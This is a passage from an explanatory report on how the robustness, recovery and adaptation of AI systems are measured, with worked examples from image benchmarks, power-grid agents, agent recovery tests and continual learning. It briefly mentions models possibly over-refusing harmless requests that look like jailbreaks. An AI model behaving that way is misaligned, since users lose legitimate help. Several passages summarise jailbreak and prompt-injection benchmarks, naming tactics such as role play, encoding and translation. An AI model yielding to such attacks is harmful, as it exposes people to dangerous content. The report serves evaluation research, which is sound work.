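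ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7. That looks like a large gain in resistance, but ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on clean photographs (23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

Relative CE_c = [(E_1,c − E_clean) + … + (E_5,c − E_clean)] ÷ [(A_1,c − A_clean) + … + (A_5,c − A_clean)]

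The relative version measures a network's drop from its baseline as a multiple of AlexNet's drop. (The printed formula lacks the inner brackets, so a programmer could subtract the clean error once instead of five times and get a different result.) On this measure, the gain from AlexNet to the ResNets disappeared. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the change negligible in their abstract, and beside one graph they suggest that robustness "in itself" declined. The ResNets' improvement under corruption seems to have come with their higher accuracy on clean images.

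Ordinary accuracy didn't fully explain the differences in mCE. The networks VGG-11 and ResNet-18 had almost the same clean error, 31.0 and 30.2 per cent, but their mCEs were 93.5 and 84.7.

A second dataset, ImageNet-P, measures resistance without checking whether the answers are right. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly altered frames, and the score is how often the classifier changes its answer from one frame to the next. A similar check could be useful after deployment, when nobody has the correct answers. But a classifier that gave every photograph the same label would get a perfect score.

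### How much ordinary accuracy predicts

If better resistance often comes from better ordinary accuracy, a resistance score should count only what is left over. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness for this purpose:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the value of acc₂ expected from acc₁ alone. It was fitted to 78 models whose developers had made no special effort to make them robust.

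"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models in 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Accuracy fell for every standard model, and a line fitted to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2 from accuracy on the original test set explained practically all the variation (r² = 1.00). For three other natural shifts, r² was between 0.83 and 0.95. Most techniques for improving robustness left models on or near the line. Training on much more data helped in several cases, but the best such model reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

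A treatment can put a model above the line without being useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculated relative robustness, which is a treated model's shifted accuracy minus that of the same model without the treatment. On a test with video frames, models trained to resist attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but for the ResNet-50 models the treatment lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. The treatment reduced ordinary accuracy so much that the models' expected shifted accuracy was low, and they exceeded it while still being less accurate than the untreated models. Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful treatment has to raise both relative robustness and the model's position relative to the line.

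A year later, in *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, to see how general the pattern was. The tasks included sorting small images and classifying satellite pictures. They plotted accuracy on a scale that stretches the ends, so that going from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. On most of the shifts, a straight line fitted with an R² above 0.97. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data moved it along the same line.

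Where the linear relationship holds, accuracy under a natural shift is nearly a second measurement of ordinary accuracy. A composite that included both would count accuracy twice, and one that used effective robustness instead would give most models a resistance score near zero. But researchers calculate R² across models that range from very bad to very good, while a buyer may be choosing among three products with about the same accuracy. A high R² is less informative for that choice, which is when a resistance score would be most useful.

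The line also fails in some important cases. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, models must detect tumours in samples from a hospital they have not seen. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new one ranging from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The trend was also weaker for images with added Gaussian noise and for one way of splitting a set of wildlife photographs. Even in the wildlife set they count as a success, R² was only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

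Later work offers reasons for the failures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. A buyer who chose the more accurate model would then tend to get the less resistant one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relationship between the two accuracies when models can rely on a spurious correlation, meaning a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. This causes problems for a shortcut to estimating resistance, in which the tester checks how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data and uses the trend in agreement to predict accuracy. The two trends nearly coincide when there is no spurious correlation, but when there is one, the agreement curve lies above the accuracy curve.

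*Data Curation Matters* (2025) repeats the line test on tables of data that include text. It uses a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight, because shifts often change how common each class is and plain accuracy can miss the effect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests whether models notice that an image is unlike their training data, which is a different ability from classifying it correctly. Across 56 image models, this ability first rose with ordinary accuracy, then declined very slightly (a correlation of −0.08) once accuracy had reached that of a standard ResNet-50.

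### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

For language models, the disturbance that testers worry about most is often a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a system to produce content that it would normally refuse to produce. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a score for this with resilience in its name. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced it in version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark:

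Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

This is the drop from baseline, with safety in place of accuracy, and it measures resistance only.

To test text models, Goel and colleagues used 1,200 hazardous prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy. They sent each prompt to the model unchanged, then sent versions rewritten with a series of known jailbreak tactics, including role play, encoding and translation. Another language model judged whether each response was safe. The underlying prompts and the judge were the same in both conditions, so in principle only the attack differed. The test of image-and-text systems was smaller, with 400 prompts and two tactics.

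| Version | Systems | Safe without attack (%) | Safe under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, text | 39 | 79.89 | 60.07 | 19.81 |
| 0.5, image and text | 5 | 83.25 | 57.98 | 25.27 |
| 1.0, text | 8 | 88.92 | 81.35 | 7.57 |

All 39 text models became less safe under attack, and 35 of them dropped by at least one grade. The grades compare a system's unsafe-response rate with that of a reference system, much as the mCE compares errors with AlexNet's. On MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a system is graded Very Good with up to 7.7 per cent unsafe responses, Fair from 23.1 per cent and Poor from 46.3 per cent. MLCommons publishes both the grade under attack, which is a form of performance under disturbance, and the Resilience Gap. X would have the better score under attack, but Y would have the smaller Resilience Gap.

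The gap depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes. Goel and colleagues weight every tactic equally and point out that weak tactics dilute the effect of strong ones. If two tactics each lower a model's score by 40 points, the gap is 40. Adding two tactics that have no effect halves the gap to 20, although the model is as vulnerable as before.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the next full version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, in October 2026. They tested eight open-weight models, this time by name, on 264 prompts in 11 categories and reported results for 11 attacks. The average gap was 7.57 points, down from 19.81, but they warn against reading the fall as progress in safety because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result. Given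 the overall average, the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero.

Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain this. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts and answered harmlessly by accident. The judge may also have failed to decode some harmful responses. Only recognising the jailbreaks would be resistance in any useful sense, and even then a model might be refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests.

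The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Under attack, unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent, the largest gap in the benchmark, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent. The two rates under attack were only one point apart, so almost all of the difference between the gaps comes from the baselines. The choice of prompts affects the baseline too. Maple and colleagues selected prompts that most of a panel of 12 systems answered safely, so that there would be safe responses for the attacks to change.

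The judge may be a bigger problem than any of this. On 859 responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. Those rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9 per cent of any set of responses, and this one flagged only 18.65 per cent under attack and 11.08 per cent without. The labelled sample came from 15 prompts and a different panel of models, and was perhaps unusually difficult. The judge's accuracy on the responses that produced the published gaps is therefore unknown. Maple and colleagues accept that its error rates may differ between the two conditions, in which case the judge's errors would account for part of the gap. They plan a larger set of human labels and a new judge for version 1.1.

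These results don't test whether the accuracy line holds for language models, because the benchmark measures safety and the disturbance is an attack. They are still a reason to be careful about assuming that it holds. Maple and colleagues treat baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties, and their smaller and larger models differed far more in resistance to jailbreaks than one would expect from the image results.

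For agents that use tools, which the MLCommons benchmark leaves out, resistance measures also need to distinguish abandoning the user's task from completing the attacker's. Maple and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in web pages and records the two outcomes separately. An agent that abandons the user's task but fails to complete the attacker's has low resistance by the first measure and high resistance by the second.

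### Faults, natural shifts and attacks

A system's average score over many disturbances can hide a complete failure under one of them. Suppose ten faults are equally likely. One system scores 1.00 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth, while another scores 0.70 under all ten. The first has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.70, but an attacker who can choose the fault will choose the tenth and reduce the first system's score to 0.

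Hendrycks and Dietterich express this difference in their definitions. Corruption robustness is the average probability of a correct answer over corruptions that occur with some real-world frequency. Robustness to attack is the lowest probability that an opponent can cause with changes up to a fixed size:

corruption robustness = average over c of P[f(c(x)) = y]

adversarial robustness = minimum over δ, with ‖δ‖ < b, of P[f(x + δ) = y]

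Here x is an input, y the correct answer, c a corruption, δ the attacker's change and b the limit on its size. For random faults, such as the flipped memory bits that Moskalenko and colleagues use, the tester can draw as many samples as needed and report an average with a margin of error. Natural shifts are harder to test because the tester cannot randomly sample next year's patients or a new hospital's scanner. The tester has only a few examples of past shifts and must assume that future ones will resemble them. For attacks, the result depends on the attacker's knowledge, budget and number of attempts. A model that fails on 2 per cent of attempts looks very resistant on average, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

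A model's resistance to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of its resistance to others. Taori and colleagues found that models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with their robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with their robustness to attacks. They don't conclude that the properties are unrelated, since some individual corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, and training against attacks helped with small changes between video frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence attackers had already learned to bypass still made a classifier noticeably steadier under ordinary disturbances.

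Attacks can also make comparisons unfair, because a disturbance designed against one system can be much milder for another. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it, while for more accurate models each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The same problem arose on a small scale in the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues tuned their attacks on three models and later noticed that one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight being tested, so its gap may be too large.

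*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures resistance in money instead of using an average. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For someone worried about a determined attacker, that is probably more informative than a success rate over a fixed list of prompts. But a composite score would need some way to combine that amount with an accuracy under fog and a survival rate for flipped bits before it had even one figure for resistance.

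## How is recovery measured?

To measure recovery, a tester has to follow a system over time, which most tests of resistance don't require. Several quantities can be calculated from the resulting performance curve, and they don't all rank the same system first. Of the three invented systems, A fell to 0.80 and stayed there, B fell to 0.50 and rose to 0.90 in 10 time units, and C fell to 0.70 and rose to 0.95 in the same time. The figures below come from their curves over a window of 20 time units.

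| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Time to the lowest point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to return to 0.90 | Over 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Share of the loss regained | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Total loss | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

All three systems fall immediately, whereas a slower fall would give operators time to step in. A and B have the same total loss, although A never recovers. C loses 0.80 before it returns to 0.90, and its later gains offset 0.55 of that loss. The resources used in recovery have to be measured from other records, such as those of staff hours, computing bills or, in the household-robot tests of *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, physical effort.

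The time to return depends on what counts as "recovered". If 95 per cent of the baseline is enough, as in the pass mark used by Moskalenko and colleagues, B needs 8.9 time units and C needs 6.2. A lower threshold can also change which of two systems recovers faster. Suppose a fourth system, D, falls to 0.50, is back at 0.86 after 2 time units and then rises slowly to 0.90 by time 30. It recovers more than four times as fast as B by the 95 per cent rule, but takes three times as long to return fully. Real curves are noisy, so the tester also has to decide how long a system must stay above the threshold, to avoid counting a single chance reading as a recovery.

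The tester also needs a rule for when to start timing. If a tool is down for six hours and the system is back to normal an hour after the tool returns, recovery took seven hours from the start of the disturbance or one hour from its end. Timing can also start when somebody notices the problem. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, a recovery agent gets 10 steps per attempt once an error detector triggers it, separate from the main agent's limit of 50. If an error goes unnoticed for 20 steps, those steps count toward the main agent's limit but not toward the recovery count.

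### Power-grid agents with false readings

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos measured recovery without setting a threshold. They tested a reinforcement learning agent that changes the connections in a simulated 14-node power grid to relieve overloaded lines. The results are averages over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. The disturbances altered the readings the agent received, but not the grid itself.

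- Random perturbations set a reading to zero or multiplied it by noise, for half an hour on average. The chance of a new one at each step ranged from 20 to 100 per cent.
- Gradient-based perturbations changed readings by up to 10 per cent at every step, in whichever direction made the agent's best action look less attractive.
- Learned perturbations came from a second agent, which had trained to find the most damaging moments and readings to attack.

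Tjhay and colleagues define degradation time as the time from the first perturbation to the lowest reward, and restoration time as the time from that low point to the highest reward afterward. A system that regains only a tenth of its lost reward still has a restoration time, and a longer measurement window can increase that time because a higher peak may occur later. They therefore also report the lowest and highest rewards and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves.

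The paper's worked example starts the clock later than its formula would. The example shows an episode in which a gradient-based attack applies perturbations at every step, so the formula would start the clock at the beginning of the episode. The example starts it around step 2,800, where the two reward curves separate, and gives a decline of about 190 steps and a restoration of about 110. By the formula, the decline would have lasted almost 3,000 steps.

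Under gradient-based attack and most of the random settings, the agent kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time. The learned attacker reduced both to below 30 per cent, but the recovery figures look quite different.

| Average result | Random (five settings) | Gradient-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation time, reward (steps) | 431–480 | 476 | 424 |
| Restoration time, reward (steps) | 393–527 | 467 | 518 |
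| Declines in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64–0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Restoration time, state of the grid (steps) | 288–339 | 452 | 1,057 |

The most damaging attack produced the fewest declines in reward, possibly because a blackout ends the episode. A collapse that ends in a blackout has no restoration to time, so the worst failures may be partly missing from the averages. Tjhay and colleagues also write that declines and restorations lasted longer under gradient-based attacks than under random ones. Their figures support this for some of the random settings, but under the mildest random setting both stages lasted longer than under gradient-based attack.

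The last row of the table uses a different curve, which tracks how closely the grid resembles the one an undisturbed agent would have produced. Restoration from the learned attacks was by far the slowest on this curve, at 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, but it was within the range for random faults on the reward curve. A tester who looked only at reward would conclude that the agent recovers from a targeted attack about as fast as from a faulty sensor. The depth of a drop was also a poor predictor of how long it lasted. In one episode, the grid took about 20 steps to recover from a large departure and about 200 to recover from a smaller one.

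### Systems that people retrain

Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues set an explicit threshold for recovery in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (2024). Their robot arm learns to sort red, green and blue objects into three boxes by watching a person. If the robot's confidence in its best guess is below 0.40, the person sorts the object instead. The researchers measured performance as the share of the last five objects that the robot sorted without help.

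They set the acceptable level at the robot's lowest performance in its first steady period, which was also 0.40, or two objects in five. They then switched off the lights that helped the robot's camera see the colours. The disrupted period began when performance reached 0. To count as recovered, the robot had to stay at an acceptable level for at least 34 objects, the length of the first steady period, and it did so for 37.

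This rule deals with lucky readings, but it makes the test easier for erratic systems. If the robot's performance had dipped to 0.20 while the lights were still on, the robot would later have needed to sort only one object in five to count as recovered. Timing also starts late, because performance reaches 0 only after the person has sorted five objects in a row.

Rimawi and colleagues count 59 points above the threshold and 23 below it in the disrupted period, so performance was acceptable 72 per cent of the time. But the person sorted 44 of those 82 objects. A manager who saw only the 72 per cent figure might not realise that the person did more than half of the sorting.

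Switching the lights back on made performance collapse again, apparently because the robot had relearned the colours in the dark, and it had to learn again to recover. A tester who assumed that recovery was complete once conditions returned to normal would have missed this second drop. The evidence comes from a single run of 208 objects, and the researchers had yet to test whether a window other than five objects would change the results.

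*Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (Faddi, da Mata and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers subjected an image-recognition model to two generative adversarial attacks and then retrained it repeatedly, so recovery again depended on people. They fitted statistical models to the results over time instead of only reading values off the performance curve. They used reliability models from software engineering to describe how misclassifications are discovered, and resilience models to describe how performance falls and recovers.

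The reliability models fitted better with covariates, which are measured variables that may explain the changes. Among the resilience models, a linear regression with interactions tracked and predicted the fall and return best. An interaction lets the effect of one variable depend on the value of another. Such a model could estimate the rest of the curve when testing ends before the system has recovered, but the estimate would apply only to a similar retraining programme. If the engineers retrained twice as often, performance might return sooner even if the original model were no more resilient.

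### Recovery within a task

For language-model agents, the disturbance is often the agent's own mistake, and testers usually count the tasks in which the agent recovered instead of measuring how long recovery took. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* counts a recovery when the agent encounters an error or ambiguity, resolves it without human help and completes the task successfully.

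The self-recovery rate divides these rescued tasks by all multi-step tasks, so it mixes how often an agent goes wrong with how well it recovers. An agent that goes wrong in 10 per cent of tasks and rescues 90 per cent of those scores 9 per cent. One that goes wrong in 60 per cent and rescues half of those scores 30 per cent, even though it leaves 30 per cent of all its tasks unrescued, compared with 1 per cent for the first agent. Dividing by only the tasks in which something went wrong would give scores of 90 and 50 per cent instead.

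The paper's figure of 28.8 per cent for a hybrid agent comes from simulated data, not from a working agent. AlShikh and colleagues, at the software company Writer, generated 3,000 task outcomes from averages and spreads that they assumed based on published work and expert advice. They list simulated data as a limitation. The numbers illustrate the formula but are not evidence of how often agents recover.

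Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* classifies about 4,000 errors that eight models made in 1,805 attempts at coding tasks. Successful attempts contained 2.09 errors on average and failed ones 2.71, and the models recovered from 95.0 per cent of the errors in successful attempts. Snorkel concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates success from failure. This reasoning is partly circular, because an attempt with a serious unrepaired error is unlikely to succeed. Failed attempts also had 30 per cent more errors, so avoiding errors may still matter.

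Other tests have every agent recover from the same failures. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks in a computer terminal, and kept the attempts that failed. Stronger models then took over with the altered files and a record of the weak model's actions. Their average success rate was 11.2 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent on the original benchmark with a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, while GPT-5 came first in recovery despite scoring only 20.2 per cent from a clean start.

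Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving problems from scratch. The change in ranking supports this, but the comparison covers five models that are now old, and GPT-5's low clean score may be partly due to the test set-up. Keeping only the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed also removes some easy ones, which could explain part of the lower average. A more informative result is that models did worse with a summary of the failed attempt than with the altered files alone, and worst with the full record. The history seems to have misled them when it should have helped them find the error.

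In November 2026, Dokme, Avsian and Heck published a much more detailed test in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 errors that ten models had made in telephone and banking support, tool use and everyday apps. For each error, they restored the state just after it, for example with roaming switched on for the wrong phone line. Twelve models resumed from these states under four conditions: with no help, with a notice that something was wrong, with the location of the error, or with a repair plan. There were 5,760 runs in total, with the two commercial models skipping the app tasks.

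The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16 per cent of recoveries without help and 27 per cent when given a plan. Across all models, the rates were 2 and 5 per cent. Telling a model that an error had occurred, or where it was, made almost no difference for most models. But some of the errors could not be fixed. When Dokme and colleagues restricted the support and tool-use tests to errors they had shown to be fixable, the best model completed 54 per cent of recoveries with a plan.

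They scored several outcomes separately, and these often disagreed:

- Correcting an error did not always save the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors in the support tasks but completed none of the recoveries, because it never achieved what the user wanted.
- Finishing a task did not always mean that the error was gone. In the app tasks, 40 of 84 successful runs left it in place, including some with a duplicate payment.
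- Some corrections did not last. In the tool-use tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with a plan later undid the correction.

The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more of the tool-use errors than Gemma-4-31B (43 per cent against 30) but completed fewer recoveries (19 against 24). Dokme and colleagues chose not to combine the measures into one score.

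They also counted the calls used per complete recovery, including those in failed attempts. On the fixable support and tool-use errors, one complete recovery with a plan took GPT-6.1-sol 21 calls and Llama-3.3-70B 415. Individual runs were of similar length, with medians between 7 and 12 calls, so most of the difference comes from how often the models failed and would disappear if a tester counted only successful runs.

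How often agents recover also depends on how easy the error is to see. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) made tools fail while agents worked on tasks in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. In later experiments with revised recovery instructions, the stronger models completed all the recoverable cases even without them, so the instructions helped only GPT-4o mini. A failed tool typically returns an error message, but an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message. An agent that rarely notices its own mistakes could therefore score near the maximum on a recovery measure based on tool failures.

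Advice on recovery can lower an agent's success rate. In Gupta's main comparisons, it changed success rates by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder, though the last two results are inconclusive because some data were missing. The revised instructions did better on six new tasks, with 161 successes in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. Two testers who wrote different instructions could therefore give the same agent quite different recovery scores.

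### Systems that rarely fail

A system that never loses performance has no recovery to measure, and one that rarely does may have a longer average recovery time than a system that fails often. Suppose system E withstands nine of ten disturbances and takes 50 time units to recover from the tenth. System F fails under all ten, taking 5 time units to recover from each of the first nine and 50 from the last. The average recovery time per failure is 50 for E and 9.5 for F, although E does at least as well as F under every disturbance.

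Recording a recovery time of 0 whenever E doesn't fail would lower its average to 5. But the recovery score would then also measure resistance, and a composite would count E's resistance twice. Leaving recovery time blank for the nine disturbances E withstood avoids this, but E's score then depends on a single, unusually hard case. If E had withstood the tenth disturbance too, it would have no recovery score, and a composite would need a rule for handling the missing value.

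The tester could increase the disturbance until E fails more often. This would give more recoveries to measure, but E would be recovering from harsher conditions than F. Tests that start every system in the same damaged state avoid that problem. Recovery-Bench and SecondChance do this with errors. ContinuityBench similarly stops an agent at set points and has it resume the same half-finished task, using an uninterrupted run as the baseline.

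Starting every agent from the same error shows what it does next, but not how often it would make that error itself. Dokme and colleagues say that their dataset doesn't describe how frequent errors are, and most of their runs continue from another model's mistake. An agent might be poor at correcting payments to the wrong person because it never makes such payments. A buyer would need both the error rate and the recovery rate to estimate how much harm goes unrepaired in use. The recovery rate also depends on general ability, since an agent that can't do a task from a clean start probably won't finish it after a mistake. UndoBench, another test that Dokme and colleagues describe, therefore reports recovery only for tasks the agent completes when there is no fault.

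Recovery time is also missing when a system has not recovered by the end of the observation window. Dropping such cases makes recovery look faster than it is. If a system recovers from one disturbance in 2 time units and does not recover from nine others within the window, its average observed recovery time is 2 time units. The share of cases recovered by a fixed time, here one in ten, is less misleading.

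### Frozen models

Many deployed models are frozen, meaning their internal settings don't change in use. If a dirty lens lowers a frozen image classifier's accuracy, the accuracy returns when somebody cleans the lens, replaces the model or restores an earlier version. In a laboratory test, it returns when the tester removes the disturbance. The measured recovery time therefore depends on the tester's schedule and would be almost the same for every frozen classifier.

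An agent with a frozen model has more ways to recover, because it can change its surroundings, for example by retrying a tool, restoring a file or switching roaming off again. The power-grid agent did not learn during its tests either, but its later actions could bring the grid back towards its undisturbed state. Some of that return may instead have come from random faults expiring after half an hour. To separate the agent's effect from the faults expiring, a tester could keep the disturbance in place for the whole window or start timing recovery when the disturbance ends.

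When people carry out the recovery, a measure can at least record their part. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, counts an agent's own corrections separately from corrections and rollbacks by the user. The count of 44 human interventions for the sorting robot serves the same purpose. If the operators count as part of the system, two vendors who sell the same frozen model can get very different recovery scores because only one has engineers on call at night.

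## How is adaptation measured?

To measure adaptation, a tester has to compare a system with what it would have been if it hadn't changed. The system's performance curve doesn't show that baseline, and the right baseline depends on the kind of change. Researchers use "adaptation" for at least four kinds of change.

- In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its internal settings while it is in use, learning from inputs that arrive without correct answers.
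- In continual learning, also called lifelong learning, a model trains on one task after another, usually without access to the earlier data.
- An agent can store its experience as notes, lessons or saved procedures while the model behind it stays frozen. The GPT-4 agents in the 2025 orchard experiment did this with their memory bank.
- Developers can retrain a model on new data and release a new version, as C's operators did.

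Continual learning has the most developed measures, including one that combines several quantities into a single score.

### Forward and backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested a model on every task each time it finished learning one. R_i,j is its accuracy on task j just after it has learned task i, T is the number of tasks, and b_i is the accuracy on task i of an untrained model with random settings. They defined three measures:

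average accuracy = [Σ R_T,i] ÷ T, over all tasks

backward transfer = [Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i)] ÷ (T − 1), for tasks 1 to T − 1

forward transfer = [Σ (R_i−1,i − b_i)] ÷ (T − 1), for tasks 2 to T

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and a large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the model has not yet trained on. The following example uses an invented model that learns three tasks, each with ten possible answers.

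| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The model ends with an average accuracy of 0.72. Its accuracy has fallen by 0.30 on task 1 and 0.10 on task 2, so its backward transfer is −0.20. Just before it trained on each later task, its accuracy was 0.10 above chance on task 2 and 0.20 above chance on task 3, so its forward transfer is +0.15.

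Backward transfer on its own would favour a model that stopped learning. If this model had stopped learning after task 1, its accuracies would have stayed as they are in that row, giving a backward transfer of 0 but an average accuracy of only 0.40. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoid this problem by using the transfer measures to choose between models with similar average accuracy.

One of their experiments shows how misleading the forgetting figure can be. Models learned 20 tasks in turn, seeing each example once. Each task used handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The last column is calculated from the first two.

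| Method | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer | Average accuracy just after learning each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Separate network for each task | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| EWC, which adds a penalty to limit forgetting | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.73 |
| GEM, which checks updates against stored examples | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.81 |

EWC forgot more than the ordinary network, which had no protection against forgetting, but it had learned more to begin with and still finished slightly ahead. The separate networks forgot nothing, because later training did not change them, but they finished far behind GEM.

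For this reason, *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), a benchmark for finding anomalies in images, also reports how far each method falls short of a model trained on all the tasks together. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) criticizes the usual forgetting measure for not accounting for the growing difficulty of the problem. A classifier that must choose among 100 classes will probably make more mistakes than it did with 10, even if it has forgotten nothing.

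Forward transfer has a similar problem, because its reference point varies between papers. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the model's accuracy just after learning a task with that of an independent model trained only on that task. If independent models reached 0.88 on task 2 and 0.85 on task 3, the invented model's forward transfer would be −0.04 instead of +0.15. Both figures are correct, because the earlier tasks gave the model a head start on the later ones, but it ended up slightly less accurate on them than the independent models.

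### A composite for continual learning

Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, combined measures like these into one score. They put seven criteria on a scale from 0 to 1 and took a weighted sum:

- accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence of training instead of only at the end
- remembering, which is 1 minus any forgetting
- positive backward transfer, which counts only improvement on old tasks
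- forward transfer
- three kinds of efficiency: model size, storage of old examples, and computation

One continual-learning paper split backward transfer into two measures because it can be negative, and the paper's scale doesn't allow negative values. The paper also dropped the chance baseline from forward transfer, so the formula gives only the average accuracy on tasks the model has not yet learned. All five methods it tested therefore scored exactly 0.10, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) applied the same formula to another set of tasks, also got about 0.1, and described the result as close to random accuracy.

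The test used small images from 100 classes, introduced ten classes at a time. The naive method kept training on each new batch. The cumulative method retrained from scratch each time on all the data so far, as a developer might when retraining a product. The other three methods (EWC, LwF and SI) were designed to limit forgetting without keeping old images.

| Method | Accuracy | Remembering | Score, equal weights | Score, second weights | Score, third weights |
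|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.514 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
| Cumulative | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.537 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.489 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| LwF | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.577 | 0.655 | 0.603 |
| SI | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.486 | 0.637 | 0.577 |

With equal weights, the naive method beats cumulative retraining by 0.0012 because it uses fewer resources, even though it is about half as accurate and loses an average of 33 percentage points of accuracy on tasks it has already learned. The two are effectively tied, since the gap is smaller than the average variation in the criteria across the three runs. With either of the other sets of weights, which give accuracy 40 per cent of the total, the naive method comes last.

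The paper gives two versions of the second set, and only the version printed with the scores reproduces those scores. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat the composite as optional and consider it most meaningful when a community has agreed on the criteria or an application makes the weights clear.

A model that learned nothing could score higher than any of the five real methods. Suppose it ignored every batch and guessed, with an accuracy of 0.10. It would get 0.10 each for accuracy and forward transfer, 0 for improvement on old tasks, and 1 each for remembering, model size and storage. If it also got 1 for computation because it did no training, its score with equal weights would be 0.60. Most of that comes from model size, storage and computation, but the model also gets full marks for remembering because it never learned anything it could forget.

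### DARPA's five measures

In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), which covered systems for very different tasks, including simulated driving, household search and the video game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme evaluated these systems. It alternated periods of learning with tests and calculated five measures from the results.

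| Measure | Comparison | Neutral value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later performance on a task, minus performance when the system first learned it | 0 |
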